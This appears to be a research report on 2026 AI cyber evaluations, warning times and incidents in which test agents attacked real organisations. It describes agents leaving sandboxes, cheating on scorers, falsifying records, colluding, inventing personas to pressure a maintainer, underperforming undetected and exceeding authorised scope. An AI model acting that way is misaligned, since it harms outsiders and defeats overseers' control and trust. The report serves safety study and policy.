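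The third explanation seems to best explain why Anthropic dropped the pledge, though the tests still mattered. Anthropic acted on an inconclusive result for Opus 4 because the safeguards were ready and not too burdensome. Even a clearer result would probably not have led to a long pause if competitors did not join.

Williams and Freund were critical of Version 3.0 at first but came to think it better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still want more commitments that don't depend on competitors, and more outside checks on a company that sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced the company to build very expensive safeguards or stop. Version 3.0 reduces that incentive mainly by making the consequences of crossing a threshold less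 severe.

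## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: cyber tests before release

The strongest case that capability tests have given warning in time comes from cyber security, even though Anthropic's policy set no threshold for cyber attacks. This is partly because evaluators can see whether an attack on a practice network got in, so they don't need specialists to mark the result. The model can also do the whole task by itself, so they don't have to recruit novices and wait eight weeks. Evaluators can therefore try something fairly close to a real attack in the weeks before a release.

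### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles, and then built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

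A real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines, while a puzzle tests only one skill. AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out such an attack. The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

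Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Every earlier model would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. Counting steps, like Google DeepMind's milestones, showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway, although later steps may be harder than early ones.

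In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the first range in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10. These figures alone don't show that the newer version was better, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of ten-attempt comparisons. Better evidence came from a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on attacks on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A test result therefore applies to the version tested, and a developer that keeps training a model needs to test it again.

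The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended network. Its builders deliberately included a route for attackers, and it has no security staff watching for intruders and no defensive software. A model also isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon become so easy that they couldn't be used to distinguish between the best models.

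### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a cyber security testing alliance with rival AI developers and other companies. AISI had early access to the model and could compare it with its predecessors on the same kinds of test, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In May, AISI described the capabilities at the time as "controlled" and warned that access to them might spread. Controlled access can give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get a similar model. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the company controlled access by its own judgement rather than under an if-then commitment.

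GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvement in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't prevent the skill just by leaving hacking out of the training. OpenAI offered a security-focused version, GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

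Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had formal cyber thresholds. It rates a model "High" if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. Before it treated any model as High, OpenAI had begun to plan and test as though each new model might reach that level. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

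| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February | First model treated as High | Released it, then strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch |
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored its agents for risky actions |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Announced limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
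| 3 September | No change | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), says the company reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the better evidence OpenAI had by September. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent ones. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

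These successes show that the abilities exist, but it is unclear whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation done with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out. The two sets of tests used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other. The public evidence in September showed a large improvement more clearly than it showed that Astra met the full definition, but OpenAI was right not to wait for more evidence.

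OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a model with stricter safeguards. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model still doesn't refuse every forbidden request, OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and monitors suspicious accounts more closely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards could interrupt legitimate users' long tasks, even when the tasks have nothing to do with cyber security.

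This warning came in time to address misuse by the public. OpenAI saw the danger, changed its plans and released the model 27 days later with stronger protections. The warning was less timely for harm a model causes by itself, because Astra was already running inside the company when the results came in. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems in July, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical.

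### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests (Gizchina, *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

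These are propensities, so a capability test would not have found the problem. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set up honeypots in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI was thus willing to release a model with Critical abilities when it seemed to respect limits, but not the next model, which respected them less reliably than the company wanted.

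The different treatment makes sense. A developer can respond to a dangerous ability by refusing requests and restricting access to the model, but those measures do little when the model oversteps its instructions while working for an honest customer. OpenAI can monitor for such behaviour, but says monitoring cannot replace good alignment.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and again rated it Critical. According to its system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. These signs of test recognition make its good scores less reassuring.

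Capability tests may become less reliable for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this is evidence that it can underperform undetected, not that it tends to. Astra's successes on cyber tests still show what it can do, but a low score from a later model of this kind would be weaker evidence of inability than it once was.

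### A harder range in December

AISI had promised ranges with better defences, and on 1 December *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the result of AISI's hardest test so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with a separate, protected area for research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. AISI did not plant a route through it. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, with no instructions on how to do it.

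GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its independent runs, which puts its true success rate above about 78% at 95% confidence. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault ended one more. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

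The models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. The result directly supports OpenAI's September decision, because one of the two definitions of Critical is devising a new attack on a hardened target when given a general goal.

The test has several weaknesses. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and left out an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. An error in the network's setup gave the models access to internal systems they were supposed to break into, and nobody was watching for intruders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also noted that the simulated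 network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI published the result, the strongest public evidence from outside OpenAI, three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. The warning that mattered for that release had come from OpenAI's own tests.

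### How much warning a trend can give

To follow progress between such ranges, AISI estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, using the same general method as METR but a success rate of 80%. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI calculated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for software.

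A doubling time can be turned into a warning time. Suppose a developer sets a threshold T and an alert at a lower level A. If horizons double every D months, the growth from A to T takes D × log₂(T/A) months, as with METR's horizons. In the worst case, a whole testing interval I passes before the developer learns of the alert, and building the safeguards takes another S months. The time left is then

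D × log₂(T/A) − I − S

With the alert at a quarter of the threshold, two doublings separate them. If I and S add up to nine months, for instance three months between tests and six to build safeguards, the results are:

| Doubling time | From alert to threshold | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (estimate of November 2025) | 16 months | 7 months |
| 5 months | 10 months | 1 month |
| 4.7 months (estimate of February 2026) | 9.4 months | About 2 weeks |
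| 4.1 months | 8.2 months | None: the safeguards come more than 3 weeks late |

AISI's February estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5 months when any one model is left out, so the choice of a single data point could decide whether the safeguards are ready on time. A developer facing a 4.7-month doubling would need an alert at about one eleventh of the threshold to regain the seven months of slack it had under the older estimate. It would then start expensive work when the danger was still far off and harder to predict.

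The nine-month figure is only an assumption. Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 safeguards 20 months before it activated them. OpenAI finished Astra's safeguards in less than four weeks, but these built on seven months of work since its first High model. Preparing safeguards before any alert therefore seems more dependable than predicting exactly when a model will reach the threshold. The interval between tests can also grow unexpectedly. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident in August and did not resume most of its testing until around 1 October.

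Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. When a model reaches four times its predecessor's level, it passes the alert and the threshold at the same time, so the formula gives no warning. AISI couldn't say whether these models had started a faster trend, partly because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

It did so even though AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps scores comparable over the years, but the resulting scores are a poor basis for an alert level because an attacker can pay for more tokens.

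The formula also needs a threshold measured in hours, but OpenAI's Critical level refers to hardened targets. AISI says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The calculation is useful for showing how quickly slack disappears, but it would be a mistake to use it to schedule safeguards.

### When other models catch up

One developer's caution protects the public only until someone releases a similar model without the same safeguards. Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards.

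AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released that February, on short cyber tasks. On cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI made little effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

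Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July, and TechInformed confirms that it later published the weights. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model jointly with AISI before then:

| Model | Weights | Average steps on The Last Ones | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
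| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was only about three months behind Mythos Preview when measured by the first completed attack. Its average was much closer to that of Opus 4.6, and by that measure it was about five months behind. By then the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and could turn about half of the flaws in ExploitBench into complete control of the target program, while Kimi K3 did this for none of the 41 flaws. A success rate of one in ten could still be enough against a weak network, since an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the network had alert staff, they might discover the attacker after the first failures.

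Some evaluators see almost no lag. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Those tasks are shorter and narrower than taking over a network. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that open models are limited more by their unreliability over a long attack than by gaps in basic knowledge. The lag therefore depends on the kind of attack and is shortest for simple ones.

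If a lag of four to seven months held, an open model comparable to the first Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, and one comparable to GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of 2026. But organisations that wait for proof that such a model exists will have no time left to prepare.

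Attackers haven't needed such advanced models. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combine freely available agent software with cheap open models, or buy access to other models from illegal resellers. They exploit old weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, but much faster than before. A threshold for attacks on hardened systems gives no warning of this harm, which comes from weaker models used at scale.

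The value of the warning therefore depends mostly on how defenders respond. When AISI published the Mythos Preview results in April, it urged organisations to install updates and control access. In December, the NCSC told them to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and conceded that none of its advice was new. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes the NCSC's annual report for the year to August, in which the agency blames years of neglected maintenance for much of the exposure. Many organisations had not fixed weaknesses they had known about for years, so a few months' notice from an AI test is unlikely to be enough for them.

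## The incidents of 2026: tests that reached real systems

Evaluators build practice networks so that models can attack them without hurting anyone. In 2026, agents in several cyber evaluations attacked real organisations instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed the main cases between 21 July and 4 August.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these. While looking, they found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents posted more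 than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got those answers too. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI would then have recorded abilities they had not shown.

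Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to the police. OpenAI identified the agents as its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI to investigate. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. Some of the records were also unreliable because the agents under investigation had looked for ways to falsify them, and METR found small falsifications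 in about 7% of those it checked. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any important removals. The counts are therefore approximate, and the conclusion about motive is plausible but less certain than the attack itself.

### Anthropic, AISI and the outside testers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own cyber evaluations. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

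The same outside partner built all four evaluations. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the record.

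AISI's incident began on 25 July and was discovered three days later, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on alert people.

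Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. Fewer runs of the same challenge might include such actions if agents couldn't find what others had left behind.

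The security company Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that another setup error had connected Irregular's tests to the internet when they were supposed to be offline. An OpenAI model then exploited a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models. Meta and Google had similar cases with an outside testing firm.

### Switching off the safeguards

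Testers had run these models without the filters that block cyber attacks in public versions, to measure their full ability. A thorough test of a dangerous capability therefore involves running the model in its most dangerous form.

Cyber tests add to the danger because they reward persistence and because evaluators run them many times. The three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it searched. At that rate, 100 runs would have a 0.4% chance of including at least one such run, while 141,000 would almost certainly include several. The rate may be much higher among runs that actually had internet access, because Anthropic searched every run in which it thought access was possible.

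| Who ran the test | Was internet access intended? | How agents reached real systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | They got out of a closed test environment |
| Anthropic's partner | No | A setup error left the connection open |
| Irregular | No | A setup error left the connection open |
| AISI | Yes, so that agents could download tools | AISI had allowed it |

In three of these four cases the remedy is fairly simple, which is to isolate the model. Even a model without filters can't harm outsiders if it can't reach them, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. OpenAI's case is harder to fix because its agents escaped from an environment designed to contain them. Testers have to decide how strong the containment should be before they know how well the model can defeat it, and the test is meant to measure something close to that ability.

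Earlier results can help with that decision, but AISI was slow to use its own. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In April it had reported that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Developers usually use results like these to decide whether to release a model, but the results are also evidence about how to run the next test.

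### Harm before release

Several of the models involved had not been released. They included an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's research model, and a model that Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule requiring developers to pass certain tests before release could not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack took place during a test.

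METR argued in 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its developer deploys it. Thieves could steal the weights, staff could misuse the model, or the model could pursue harmful aims of its own while the company used it internally. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to be more open about models they haven't released. The incidents are good evidence for the concern about models acting by themselves, although the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks rather than some larger aim. They provide no new evidence about theft or misuse by staff.

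Running the same tests earlier would not have helped, since the harm would just have happened earlier. Developers need to check the containment, and how the model behaves when it meets a boundary, before they run a full capability test without safeguards.

OpenAI also had warnings that didn't depend on any test score. According to the contents list of OpenAI's technical report, the agents' first unexpected communication was in May, and agents caused an outage of an internal system in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. At least five weeks passed between the first sign and the attack, which was probably enough time to stop the tests, though perhaps not to rebuild the environment.

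Part of the explanation is that the companies had focused on other things. OpenAI had mainly monitored training runs and the internal use of its best models, which it considered the highest risks. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. It concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outsiders.

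*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a related complaint from Alan Chan of GovAI, who said that companies run models internally with safeguards off and without much safety testing, so the evaluations they publish may not represent the conditions in which the models have been used. A score for the public version, with its filters on, is weak evidence of the risk from an internal version without them.

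### What the models could do and what they did

Capability tests had shown that models of this kind could carry out long attacks, but not that a model would deceive a stranger or attack a company unrelated to its task. Anthropic tests behaviour before release, but its audits gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

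After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the successor to Mythos 5, so its lower rate is probably not due to a lack of skill. A developer could not have predicted the difference from the models' capabilities alone.

AISI found a change in the other direction at OpenAI. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release in a simulation with no connection to live systems, again without cyber filters, and recorded how often the model attacked software suppliers outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates. Socket quotes the result of a different test by OpenAI, which points the opposite way:

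| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | Not given | 48% | 0% |

AISI's figures combine tendency with skill, because a model has to try the attack and also succeed:

P(completed attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Greater skill alone could account for the whole increase from 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 29.2% for Astra, so the increase doesn't mean that Astra was nearly five times as inclined to attack. If both newer models had tried in 40% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed to succeed in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often, which suggests that it tried more often too.

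Other details make it hard to rank the two models. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra occasionally completed an attack on others.

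OpenAI had other evidence that Astra was better behaved. In more than 54,000 simulated internal programming tasks that OpenAI ran, monitors flagged Astra for serious misconduct about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies' results and AISI's could both be right, since a model can respect limits in the situations its developer trains and tests for and ignore them in others. Tests of propensity are therefore needed, but a good score on one applies only to situations like those in the test.

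Models may also recognise a simulation, which AISI calls the main limitation of its study. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It is unknown whether they would have taken the same actions on the real internet.

### Bad containment or bad behaviour

Some people think these incidents mostly show careless testing. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not cut its agents off from the network. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no filters. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made things worse by leading the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope.

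Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July, saying that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of the simulation. It has since withdrawn much of that defence. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the original record and edited the evidence the model saw. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change what the model did, although it became more likely to acknowledge that real harm was possible. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies, shown the same outputs without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

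Opus 4.7 failed in another way. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but less with Mythos 5.

Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

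Poor containment explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. AISI's report also supports this, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

A second defence of the tests is that the behaviour would have appeared anyway once people used the models, perhaps with worse results. AISI says it exists to find such behaviour early. This defence is convincing when applied to people who run a capable model without filters, including some trusted partners with access to Mythos 5 and people who download open-weight models. It is less convincing when applied to ordinary customers, because Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyber attack, and found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. The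 tests probably revealed a real danger early, but testers could have learned much of this in a sealed simulation, as AISI did with Astra, without involving people who had never agreed to take part.

### Pauses, new rules and what has resumed

Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and that Anthropic then revealed a pause of its own. Gioino writes that OpenAI paused training again in late September after another escape. OpenAI now requires its strictest security for all cyber-related work and for any work with Astra, the model it rated Critical. When it announced this requirement, many tasks were still on hold until they could move to safer environments, and safety research was to move first.

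Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

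- Cut the test off from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, offline and under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may not do, because a false claim that it has no internet access can lead it to treat real systems as fake.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

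AISI adopted similar rules, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test. The restriction makes tests safer but somewhat less realistic, since real attackers can download whatever they need. Irregular also paused its evaluations and began work on guidance for containing cyber tests.

More monitoring will not catch every incident. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably detected behaviour like that in the incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

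By December AISI was running demanding cyber tests again. It had disabled the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, as usual, but Mathur reports that it had also disabled internet access. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so outside testing of unreleased models had also resumed. The model's release in November suggests that OpenAI had restarted at least part of its own work, but it is unclear whether the September pause has formally ended.

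With the internet off, the setup error in Zero Energy made the result harder to interpret but did not expose anyone outside the test.

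## Outside evaluators: independence, burden of proof and law

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI gave it access. Developers usually decide which models outside evaluators see and when, and often what they may publish. People who think AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether evaluators who depend on developers in this way reduce the danger.

Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complained that most AI policy organisations act as if they had to persuade policymakers, when most policymakers have never heard of the risk of human extinction. In a later essay he applied this complaint to evaluators. He argued that their work does harm, that funders should stop increasing their support, and that the work should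 perhaps stop.

### The case against evaluators

Alfour thinks tests achieve little unless the law compels someone to act on the results. He bases this on Apollo Research's account of how its evaluations would reduce risk. The account's first two assumptions were that regulations would require independent audits and would require action when an audit raised concerns. Alfour wrote that no such regulation existed, and that evaluations were drawing people and money away from the effort to pass one.

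He also objects that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely that is. Alfour thinks a company that wants to take such a risk should first have to prove that its research is safe. Evaluators instead let the company carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. AISI states that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", so passing its tests could not provide the proof Alfour wants.

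Finally, Alfour argues that evaluators depend on the companies they test. He quotes METR's chief executive, who said she would not describe its early work as "actually providing meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to raise an alarm. Unnamed insiders told him that they would lose access to models if they criticised the companies in public. Many senior evaluators have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and criticism could harm their chances of working at such companies again.

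Readers of the essay disputed each of these points. Some listed laws that already existed. Others argued that legislators can't easily require tests until somebody knows how to run them. If capable evaluators already exist, a law only has to make their voluntary work compulsory.

One reader replied that companies may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, so the burden of proof was on the public before any evaluator existed. The reader compared AI to medicines. American drug makers once sold what they liked, and the government did not require them to prove both safety and effectiveness until 1962, after earlier laws had prepared the way and a disaster had caused a public outcry.

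This reply is right about where the burden of proof lies by default, but tests can be used whichever side bears it. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not show that the model didn't need them, so in that case the burden was on the developer. Alfour's objection applies to laws and policies that let a developer proceed when the evidence is unclear, rather than to testing itself.

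Another reader, who thought the essay overstated its case, worried about complacency. An official who hears that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may relax, and later regret that nobody pushed harder. This is a good reason for evaluators to say how long their reassurance is likely to last, but it doesn't justify selecting results for their effect, since officials would soon stop trusting evaluators who did that.

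### What the laws require

The main laws on advanced AI differ in whether they make developers test their models, publish what they do, or let outsiders check it:

| Rule | When it applies | Duty to test or report | Role of outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by attacking them | Testers may be internal or external |
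| Code of practice under the AI Act | Published in July 2025, voluntary | Developers that sign evaluate models throughout their life | Required, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments for new models | Developers disclose how far outsiders were involved, but need no audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Largely follows SB 53 | Largely follows SB 53 |
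| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Companies monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions | Companies work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

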